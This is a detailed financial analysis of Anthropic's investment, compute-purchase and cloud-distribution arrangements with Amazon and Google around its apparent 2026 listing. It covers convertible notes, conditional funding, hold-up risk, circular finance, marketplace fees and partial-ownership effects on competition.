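Amazon records gains on the notes in accumulated other comprehensive income, a part of shareholders' equity, rather than in net income. These gains totaled $36.3 billion at the end of March 2026. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's net income fell by 2.4% to $20.69 billion in the third quarter. The notes gained more than twice that amount in the same quarter.

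Conversion moves part of the gain into profit. When some notes became preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of about $4.5 billion in income. It then added $12.3 billion because a new funding round had raised the price of the preferred stock. The two gains make up the $16.8 billion that The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* identified in that quarter's pre-tax income. In the second quarter, the increase on the preferred stock was $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

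The listing will probably produce another such gain. At the average conversion price, the notes that converted had a principal of about $1 billion, and they became shares worth $24.3 billion. If Amazon accounts for them as it did for earlier conversions, about $23 billion will move into its fourth-quarter profit. Converting all the notes at once would have moved well over $140 billion.

Amazon may have preferred to avoid a one-off gain of that size. It would have been far larger than the profits of Amazon's own business, and later falls in the value of the shares could have produced equally conspicuous losses. Until the notes convert to shares, those swings stay out of Amazon's net income. But Amazon has not given this as its reason for keeping the cap, and the legal explanations are at least as plausible.

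The cap means that Anthropic will keep recording these charges. Each one-dollar rise in its share price adds about $1.55 billion to the value of the rollover notes, and so roughly that much to its reported loss. The shares gained $5.91 over their first two days of trading, which alone would result in a charge of around $9 billion if the price held until the end of the quarter. A fall in the price would improve Anthropic's reported results.

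### Money that depends on targets

Amazon and Google attached quite different conditions to the later money they promised in April 2026.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional money promised in April 2026 | up to $30 billion | up to $20 billion |
| Main condition | Anthropic's revenue | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity |
| Not yet drawn before the listing | $20 billion | $15 billion |
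| Not yet drawn after the listing | $10 billion | $15 billion |

Google's contract is a note purchase agreement. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can withhold the money that depended on it. The undrawn amount had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion before the listing, which suggests either that Anthropic had met the first conditions or that Google had not insisted on them.

Google bought $10 billion of shares at the listing through an option in the same agreement, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) had described beforehand. Anthropic therefore received that money without meeting the remaining revenue targets for it, and Google got its shares without waiting to see whether Anthropic would ask for the money.

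None of Amazon's $20 billion facility was available to Anthropic at the start, according to Amazon's first-quarter report. Amazon makes more of the money available as it reaches milestones in delivering computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to draw it. Before the listing, Anthropic would have issued new convertible notes in return, but it would now issue common stock. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

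The facility probably fell from $20 billion to $15 billion by the middle of 2026 because Amazon used an option described in the same report. The option let Amazon invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds and reduced the facility by the same amount. Amazon bought $10 billion of preferred stock in the second quarter, of which $5 billion was the payment due immediately under the April deal. The other $5 billion probably came from the option, in which case Amazon had not yet paid out any of the remaining conditional money.

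Under these terms, Amazon cannot withhold the money just because it dislikes something Anthropic has done. It could in theory hold the money back by delivering computers late, but that would also delay its own income from renting them out. The arrangement resembles a supplier's loan, since the money becomes available at about the time Anthropic has to start paying for new capacity.

A revenue target ties Google's investment more closely to Anthropic's commercial decisions. Anything that slowed sales, including delaying a product, could put a payment at risk. This could influence Anthropic without any instruction from Google, because Anthropic would know it could lose the money. The strength of the incentive depends on how hard the targets are to reach.

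Rijo found that, in the public contracts, Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's money, the units of capacity behind Amazon's, and several conversion prices. US securities rules allow a company to leave out contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not "material", meaning important to an investor's decision. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had already passed the revenue targets, which would make them a formality, or whether the targets were well above its own forecasts, which would make Google's promise worth much less than $10 billion.

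Anthropic's other suppliers have made similar arrangements. Zinner reports that AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and paid half of that early, at the listing. Broadcom's financing is more restrictive than Amazon's or Google's. Its notes can total $42 billion, but Anthropic can use them only to cover the rent on Broadcom's equipment and never receives cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest.

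### Whether the conditions still matter after the listing

Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion from the public offering and the private placement after fees and expenses. By Mowshowitz's reading of the first public filing, it already had about $131 billion on hand. The total was nearly $250 billion, before subtracting what it spent in the autumn. The $25 billion that Amazon and Google had yet to provide was about a tenth of that.

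Anthropic therefore has little near-term need for the money it would receive by meeting the conditions. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and it could pay for these from the share sales alone. It can also raise more by selling stock on the public market, which it could not do when it signed the contracts in April.

Over a longer period, Anthropic will need far more money than it raised, because its commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Most of that money will have to come from revenue. If revenue fell well short, Anthropic could miss Google's targets while its share price was also low, which would make selling new stock expensive. Google's $10 billion would then be unavailable when it was most useful, though it would cover only a small part of the bills.

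Amazon's $15 billion would be more dependable in those circumstances because it isn't tied to Anthropic's sales. But if Anthropic sold shares at the market price, it would have to give up more of them for each dollar. It would also have new bills for the capacity that made the money available.

At the listing, Google could still withhold $20 billion but chose to pay half of it at once, which is also some evidence that it does not value these conditions as a means of pressure. Zinner notes that the existence of such contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. With this much cash, Anthropic could turn down the remaining $25 billion far more easily than it could do without the computers that Amazon and Google supply.

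## Commitments to buy computing and chips

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion on computing from Amazon and Google, about four and a half times what the two companies have invested in it. Anthropic must pay even if it turns out not to need the computers.

### What a purchase commitment is

A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for a minimum amount of something whether or not the buyer uses it. Under an ordinary cloud contract, the customer rents computers by the hour, pays only for what it uses and can stop at any time. A large customer may accept a minimum to get a lower price, or to persuade the provider to build capacity it would not otherwise risk building.

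Amazon's and Google's contracts contain a "true-up", according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments can encourage it to favor the suppliers it has them with. Until Anthropic has used up a minimum, more of that supplier's computing costs it nothing extra, while a rival's computing adds to its bills. Anthropic buys computing from many companies, so the minimums clearly don't forbid it to buy elsewhere, as an exclusivity clause would.

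A purchase commitment also differs from a loan, in which the lender hands over money and the borrower then owes it back. Sean points out that the cloud companies earn revenue from the commitment only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity.

Amazon's loans to Anthropic are linked to the commercial contracts in one way. When the remaining convertible notes mature, Amazon may choose to collect what it is owed through a "set-off", keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements instead of receiving cash (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

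### How much Anthropic has promised

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | $110.0 billion | about $121.3 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's total commitments | 12% | 13% |

Anthropic owes both minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted by Lichtenberg. The yearly figures are simple averages, and the real bills will probably start lower and rise as new data centres open.

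Anthropic signed the Google contract in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October. The first public version of the prospectus put the minimum at about $114.5 billion, and an amendment a week later raised it to $121.3 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from suppliers including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending partly on how much capacity arrives. Zinner notes that Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

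The table's total is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Amazon's and Google's minimums together average $27.5 billion a year, about a quarter of that amount.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google would take 41% of that yearly figure. At the second quarter's pace, with revenue of $11.6 billion, they would have taken 59%. Because the commitments are fixed, their share of revenue would rise again if revenue fell.

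The two minimums also average $6.9 billion a quarter, less than the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sean. As long as Anthropic wants more computing than it can get, the minimums barely constrain it. They would matter if demand for Claude dropped, or if another supplier offered much better or cheaper chips.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion of commitments it has due in the year after September.

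Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If Anthropic orders too little, its customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he described planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that Anthropic could still meet its obligations if demand was weaker than expected.

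### How Anthropic came to depend on its suppliers

Anthropic needs enormous numbers of specialised chips to train and run Claude, and these have been in short supply. When it announced the April 2026 agreement with Amazon, Anthropic admitted that growth in consumer use had made its service slower and less reliable at peak hours. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled in about four months. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its coding and office products surprised the company, which rushed to find more capacity.

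In a shortage, a supplier can influence a customer by choosing whom to serve first. A contract entitles Anthropic to the capacity it has already ordered, but not to extra capacity it might suddenly want. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Google needs TPUs for its own Gemini models. Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, which signed a $100 billion cloud deal with Amazon two months before Anthropic signed its own, GeekWire reported. If Trainium chips ran short, Amazon might have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

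Software makes this dependence harder to end. An AI model could in principle run on any sufficiently large computer, but to run it fast and cheaply, engineers write low-level programs that control how each chip moves data and does arithmetic. They must substantially rewrite and test a program tuned for Trainium before it can run on a TPU or an Nvidia chip.

In April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon says Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with engineers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, about subjects from low-level optimisation to the design of future chips. This collaboration should help Claude run better on Trainium and make the chips better suited to it. It also means part of Anthropic's engineering work would lose its value if the company left Amazon.

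Custom chips tie a customer to its cloud provider more strongly than Nvidia's do. Many companies rent out Nvidia chips, so a customer can change providers and keep most of its software. A customer that leaves Trainium or the TPU has to rewrite software as well as find new data centres.

How long a move takes depends on whether the replacement capacity already exists. The TPU agreement that Anthropic (2026) announced with Google and Broadcom in April will only start to provide capacity in 2027. Anthropic got capacity much faster from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX that already had large numbers of Nvidia chips. It made its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026 and expected to have all the capacity by December, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the Amazon and Google minimums combined. A company with enough money can therefore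 add a lot of computing in seven months if a supplier already has the chips.

Anthropic can also move the work of answering customers' questions with Claude more easily than it can move training. Each request is small, and Anthropic can send it to any data centre that has a working copy of the model. A training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, and moving it partway through means getting the whole system to work again on different machines.

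### Hold-up

Economists say "hold-up" occurs when a supplier exploits a customer that cannot easily leave. The customer first makes an investment that is useful only with that supplier, such as writing software for its chips. The supplier can then demand better terms because leaving would be expensive for the customer. No public evidence shows that Amazon or Google has done this to Anthropic, but a hypothetical delay during a training run illustrates how it could work.

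Suppose Anthropic is training a model on 60 blocks of Trainium chips and Amazon is due to deliver another 40 blocks on day 30. The run needs 8,800 block-days of work. With 60 blocks for the first 30 days and 100 blocks after that, it would finish on day 100. If the extra blocks arrived on day 90 instead, it would finish on day 124.

Suppose also that each day of delay costs Anthropic $40 million in lost profit, so the 24 days cost it $960 million. It could instead rent Nvidia chips and rewrite its training software for $500 million. That would delay the model by only five days, which would cost another $200 million and bring the total to $700 million. Amazon could offer to deliver on time in return for a new concession, and Anthropic would be better off accepting anything that cost it less than $700 million. The concession might be cash, a larger minimum, or a higher price for the next generation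 of chips.

If Anthropic had already tested its training software on both kinds of chip, switching might cost only $100 million, and it would refuse any concession worth more than that. A customer may therefore pay to keep a second supplier ready even when it does not expect to switch.

The contracts give Anthropic limited protection against such a delay. Anthropic can end the Amazon or Google agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and then fails to fix the breach. A supplier that delivered 60 days late might have fixed the breach by then, but the model would still be late. Anthropic could seek compensation, but a legal dispute would probably last longer than the training run.

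The cause of a late delivery would also be hard to determine. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Local opposition, slow grid connections and construction problems can all delay a data centre. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some Nvidia-type chips it rents from others were arriving later than planned. If a supplier blamed the electricity grid for a delay, Anthropic might be unable to tell whether the supplier had also given another customer priority.

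### Why hold-up might not work

Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers besides Amazon and Google are Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Sean and Zinner describe the terms of their agreements with Anthropic.

| Supplier | Size of commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
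| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | As with Google and Amazon, and it can also cancel blocks that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Only the Microsoft contract is known to let Anthropic cancel individual blocks that arrive late or never arrive. This helps protect Anthropic against hold-up, because it can spend the money elsewhere without having to prove that the whole contract has failed. Zinner says the Google and Amazon minimums are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", which may give some similar relief.

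The SpaceXAI contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceXAI can also end them on 90 days' notice, so they are a less reliable backup than their size suggests. SpaceXAI might itself be able to get better terms from Anthropic by threatening to withdraw $3.1 billion of computing a month.

Anthropic has also built software to reduce its dependence on any one chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", which took years to build and assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it manages all this computing as "a single, fungible pool", according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

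"Fungible" probably overstates how interchangeable the chips are. In April, Anthropic said that using several kinds of chip lets it match each task to the hardware that suits it best, which implies that tasks run less well on some chips than on others. If every chip is already busy, the software also cannot make up for the loss of a supplier, and Anthropic would have to do less work.

The number of suppliers also makes the chips look more varied than they are. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom from 2027. Rijo counts $161.2 billion in equipment leases between Anthropic and Broadcom. If all that equipment is TPUs and the leases are fully included in the $900.9 billion, chips designed by Amazon or Google account for about 44% of Anthropic's commitments, compared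 with the 26% it owes the two companies directly.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing. This removes Amazon and Google as providers of the data centres, but does less to reduce Google's importance as a chip designer if many of the data centres use TPUs.

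### What Amazon and Google would risk

Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, more by some measures than by others. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that a year of Anthropic's minimum spending equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue and 4.1% of Alphabet's. Either company could survive losing that income. But Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of AWS's backlog, the roughly $578 billion of future business that customers had under contract at the end of September.

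Anthropic also matters to Amazon as proof that its Trainium chips work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Amazon links tighten* calls Anthropic a key customer for showing that the chips can train models. SemiAnalysis said AWS was completing well over a gigawatt of data centres for Anthropic, its "anchor customer". Amazon could rent those buildings to someone else, but a public quarrel with Anthropic would make other AI developers more cautious about writing software for Trainium. It would also put at risk the fees Amazon earns from reselling Claude.

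Both companies' shareholdings give them a further reason for restraint. In the example above, Amazon could gain at most $700 million from hold-up. At the listing price, its shares and remaining notes were worth about $289 billion, so a fall of a quarter of one percent in Anthropic's share price would cancel that gain. Google's stake was worth $147 billion, so a fall of about half a percent would cancel a gain of the same size. A serious delay to a major model could easily cause a larger fall.

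The shareholdings protect Anthropic less well against small, inconspicuous demands. If Amazon overcharged Anthropic by a dollar, it would lose only about 15 cents as a shareholder, or 24 cents if it converted all its notes, and keep the rest. Owning part of a customer therefore gives a supplier much more reason to avoid damaging that customer than to avoid overcharging it. This calculation leaves out any benefit to Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova models if Claude fell behind.

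### Whether the investors' money comes back to them

Critics call these deals circular because Amazon pays Anthropic for shares and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Suppose Amazon invests $100, Anthropic spends the $100 on AWS, and AWS spends $60 to provide the service. Amazon has then obtained $100 of shares for $60. It also reports the $100 it got back as cloud revenue, which its investors may mistake for independent demand.

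The timing of the deals gives the charge some support. Amazon announced its investment of up to $25 billion on the same day as Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on AWS. Even the full investment would cover less than a quarter of that spending.

| | Amazon | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested by the end of the listing | $18 billion | $33 billion | $51 billion |
| Invested if it pays all it has promised | $33 billion | $43 billion | $76 billion |
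| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $231.3 billion |
| Money invested so far, as a share of the minimum | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| All money promised, as a share of the minimum | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| Years of average minimum spending covered so far | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Even if Amazon and Google pay everything they have promised and Anthropic spends all of it on their computers, about two-thirds of the minimum has to come from elsewhere. These percentages are somewhat too high because some of the early investment paid for computing that Anthropic used before the current commitments began. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is more circular by this measure, since Amazon invested half as much as OpenAI promised to spend.

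But the totals cover up to ten years, and the money Amazon and Google have already invested would cover the contracts' minimums for nearly two years. The charge could therefore be true for a while, though false for the contracts as a whole. Testing it for a particular year requires knowing where Anthropic's cash came from.

The charge was largely right for the first half of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.2 billion, and Zinner reports that it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have covered more than $1 billion of that spending. Amazon alone bought $1.3 billion of Anthropic's notes in the second quarter of that year. Nobody can trace Amazon's particular dollars, but some of the investors' money clearly went to cloud companies.

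By 2026 Anthropic's revenue from customers covered its computing costs. Computing and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of the year and 58% in the third quarter. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its computing bills for the second and third quarters of 2026 alone came to more than $15 billion.

Most of what Amazon and Google invested in 2026 was therefore still in Anthropic's accounts and could go back to them later. Anthropic has told investors it may spend the proceeds of the listing, which include Google's $10 billion, on computing and other things. Broadcom's rent-only notes are a purer case of circular finance.

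The circular arrangement would be most dangerous to Amazon and Google in a downturn. If Anthropic's sales fell far enough, it might be unable to pay for the computing it had ordered, even though its contracts required it to. Amazon and Google would then have unused capacity in their data centres, and their shares in Anthropic, which might otherwise have offset the loss, would lose value at the same time.

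## Selling Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds

Amazon and Google also handle a large part of Anthropic's sales. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' software and AI models to their own customers. The share was 11% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*).

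### How a customer buys Claude

A bank that already keeps its records on AWS can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock without adding a new supplier to its payment system. The bank's software sends requests to Bedrock and receives Claude's answers, and the charges appear on its usual AWS bill. Google sells Claude in much the same way through Vertex AI.

Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for the service, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on a confidential draft of the prospectus. But Amazon runs the model. According to its Bedrock documentation, copies of each developer's models run in accounts that only Amazon's staff control, so the developer normally can't see customers' requests or the answers. Anthropic therefore knows less about a bank that uses Bedrock than about one that buys Claude directly.

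| | Bought from Anthropic | Bought through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets Claude's price | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who runs the model | Anthropic, on computers it mostly rents | Amazon |
| Who handles the customer's requests | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Who bills the customer | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Who bears the computing cost | Anthropic | Anthropic |

If the bank had used $100 worth of Claude in a month in 2025, Amazon's fee would have averaged about $16, leaving Anthropic with about $84. Anthropic would still have recorded the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a sales and marketing cost.

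Anthropic also has to pay for the computing used to serve customers who come through partners, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon can therefore earn money from the bank's $100 both through its fee and by supplying the computers.

Anthropic has to wait for Amazon or Google to pass on money that customers may already have paid. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was owed $909 million for sales, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic has warned that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. Amazon may also be able to set off the money it collects against its convertible notes.

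### Why Anthropic counts the whole $100

Accounting rules distinguish between a principal, which is responsible for providing a product, and an agent, which arranges the sale for someone else. A principal records the full price as revenue, while an agent records only its commission. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets Claude's price and delivers the service.

OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about how to record revenue, depending on their contracts. Reuters reported in June 2026, however, that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars.

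Subtracting payments to sales partners from revenue would not change Anthropic's profit, but it would make the company look less dependent on the cloud marketplaces. Anthropic paid these partners about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that amount would have reduced its revenue for the period from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion, and the marketplaces' share of revenue from the reported 48% to about 38%.

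### How much the clouds keep

Reuters' estimate of 16 cents per dollar is for 2025, when Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales. The fee was much smaller in 2024. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, citing The Information, puts that year's payments at about $1.3 million, or roughly one cent per dollar. Anthropic's filing implies a 2024 fee closer to eight cents, since it reported that fees to all its sales partners rose by $341 million in 2025.

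Fees then grew much faster than sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid its sales partners $2.7 billion more than a year earlier, an increase that Haranas presents as the total. The total was between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion, because all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs came to only $120 million in the first half of 2025. If all the fees went to the three cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, more than twice the 2025 rate.

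The fee may be partly a share of profit. Anthropic told investors that its sales and partnership costs could vary as a percentage of revenue with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service", which would be odd if every cloud took a fixed percentage of the price. If a cloud instead took half of what was left after computing costs, its fee on $100 of Claude sales would be $16 when computing cost $68 and $35 when it cost $30, under the same contract.

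Anthropic's computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Those figures include the cost of training models, so they overstate the change in the cost of serving a customer.

Some evidence suggests a lower fee. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that leaving out the clouds' cut would reduce the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. For the first half of 2026, that would be $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion, or 13 to 21 cents per dollar of marketplace sales, and other partners would have received the remaining $1 billion or more. But the 6% to 10% range also fits 2025, when the fees were just under 8% of revenue, so the source may have been describing that year. The rate probably rose in 2026, but by an uncertain amount. Anthropic also mentioned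 possible "changes in the terms" of its distribution agreements, so bargaining could have affected the rate.

### How much revenue comes through the clouds

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Through cloud marketplaces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | about $5 million | 11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | about $124 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $7.8 billion | 48% |
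| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $6.8 billion (inferred) | about 40% (inferred) |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | about $14.6 billion | 44% |

The first public version of the prospectus, in October 2026, put the marketplaces' share at 48%, based on figures through the end of June. The final version added the third quarter and put the share at 44%. Some reports confused the two periods. For example, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives 48% as the share for January to September.

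The marketplaces' share of revenue was 48% in the first half of the year and 44% over the first nine months, so it must have been about 40% in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives that quarter's revenue as $17.0 billion. About $10.2 billion of it therefore came from outside the marketplaces, more than the $8.5 billion Anthropic earned outside them in the first half. Marketplace sales also grew, but direct sales grew faster. One quarter is too short a period to show whether this change will last.

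Published figures do not divide the 2026 sales among Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google, and Microsoft began selling Claude on its cloud late that year. Without that breakdown, it is impossible to say how much Anthropic would lose if one of the three stopped selling Claude.

The marketplaces together matter far more to Anthropic than any single customer. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, and McEachran reports that no customer provided more than 10% in 2026. But a large customer may buy Claude through a cloud, so the same revenue can count toward both the customer's share and the marketplaces'.

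### The promise of future models

In 2024, the CMA described a long-term commitment by Anthropic to give AWS customers around the world access to "future generations" of Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's model marketplace. The commitment is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can sell the same models elsewhere and Amazon can sell competing ones.

The public description omits most of the details that determine how much the promise restricts Anthropic. It gives no deadline for putting a new model on Bedrock and doesn't specify whether Anthropic must offer every model or only some from each generation. This could matter if Anthropic wanted to restrict access to a new model. Such details may have been in the text that the CMA removed immediately after its description of the promise.

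Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services is also non-exclusive. Amazon told the CMA that its engineers would use Claude through Bedrock to improve existing applications and create new products across its businesses. Amazon can therefore use Claude to build a product that competes with one of Anthropic's. It would still pay for Claude, and Anthropic could license the model to Amazon's competitors.

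Google's agreement, signed in March 2024, lets it distribute Claude on Vertex AI and is also non-exclusive. The CMA did not mention a promise of future models in Google's case, though it published less about that agreement. Zinner reports that by October 2026, Google and Microsoft were also buying Claude for their own use or products.

The public accounts of the 2026 agreements don't mention any change to the promise or to Amazon's licence, but they are mainly about investment and computing, and Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts it filed. The 2024 descriptions are still the most detailed available, though they may be out of date.

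### What Amazon and Google can learn

Anthropic warned investors that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Claude's standard prices are public, but discounts for particular customers are more sensitive, as is information about which customers are increasing or reducing their use of Claude.

This information could help Google sell Gemini. If a large customer's spending on Claude doubled in three months, Google's sales staff would know that the customer had found a valuable use for AI and roughly what it was paying. They could then offer Gemini for slightly less. Anthropic couldn't easily do the same to Google, because Google doesn't sell Gemini through Anthropic.

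Amazon and Google each see only the Claude sales on their own cloud platform, not sales on the other's platform or directly from Anthropic. As suppliers of computing, they may also learn about Anthropic's operations. Anthropic warned that this knowledge could help them develop competing products, but it did not report that either company had misused information. Contracts may restrict which employees can see what they learn, but no such restriction is public.

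### Whether the clouds would favour their own models

Anthropic has warned that the cloud companies might promote their own models ahead of Claude, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) in *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026). While still selling Claude, they could, for example, pay their sales staff more for selling Gemini or Nova, recommend those models to new customers, or include them in a discount on other cloud services. Anthropic would struggle to detect this because it would see only slower sales growth than it expected.

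Google has a reason to steer Claude customers toward Gemini, since it keeps all the profit on Gemini but only a fee on Claude. Suppose a customer wants to buy $100 of Claude through Vertex AI and either model costs $40 to run. Google would make $60 by selling the customer $100 of Gemini instead. If its fee on Claude is $35, trying to switch the customer means giving up a certain $35 for a chance of earning $60.

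The customer might reject Gemini and buy Claude from Amazon instead, leaving Google without a fee. Google would gain from pushing Gemini only if more than 58% of such customers accepted it. With a fee of $16, the threshold would be only 27%. A higher fee costs Anthropic money on every sale but gives the cloud company more reason to sell Claude.

Customers are less likely to accept a substitute if they have built their software around Claude or think it is clearly better. A cloud company could also lose more than its fee if these customers leave, since a customer that moves its AI work to another cloud may move its data and other software too. Google and Amazon could more easily steer new customers with no preference to another model, or customers with simple tasks that several models can do equally well.

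The sales figures suggest that Amazon and Google have promoted Claude, or at least have not held it back much. Claude's sales through cloud marketplaces grew from about $5 million in 2023 to $14.6 billion in nine months of 2026, while both companies were selling their own models. Sales might have been higher without those competing models, but there is no way to measure this from the published figures.

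Anthropic presents the arrangement as both an advantage and a risk. According to 龙, it told investors that the clouds' sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that no single organisation could easily match. Without them, it would need many more sales staff and have to persuade each large company to approve it as a supplier.

Anthropic also has a reason to sell directly where it can. If the clouds keep about 35 cents of each dollar, moving $1 billion of sales from their marketplaces to Anthropic's own service would save it about $350 million in fees, before the cost of finding and supporting those customers. The CMA noted in 2024 that Vertex AI and Anthropic's direct service compete for some of the same customers.

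If Amazon stopped selling Claude, its customers could buy the model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. Some would do so quickly, especially those who care more about using Claude than about staying with one cloud. Others would have to move data, get new security approvals or renegotiate contracts, and might choose another model on Bedrock instead. Anthropic's loss would depend mainly on how many customers switched models, whereas Amazon would lose its fees on all its Claude sales.

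## How a share of profits without control can change competition

When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but owns 13.4% of the company that gained it. Amazon is in a similar position with its Nova models. Even without voting rights, these stakes can affect how Google and Amazon price and develop their own products.

### Financial interest and control

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes an investor's financial interest, meaning its claim on a company's profits, from its control over what the company does. An investor with 40% of the profits and no control would affect competition very differently from one with 15% of the profits and complete control.

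A silent financial interest is a share in a company's profits without any say in its decisions. It changes the owner's incentives because the owner gets back part of any profit it loses to the other company. The other company's incentives stay the same. Anthropic, for example, owns no part of Google, so it gains nothing when Gemini makes more money.

Anthropic's prices could still change, though. If Google charged more for Gemini, Claude would face weaker competition and Anthropic could charge more too.

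### What Google gets back when it loses a sale

Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and some customers leave. For each sale it loses, its stake returns:

recovered profit = *s* × *d* × *m*

Here *s* is Google's share of Anthropic's profits, *d* is the fraction of lost Gemini sales that go to Claude, and *m* is Anthropic's profit on each of those sales.

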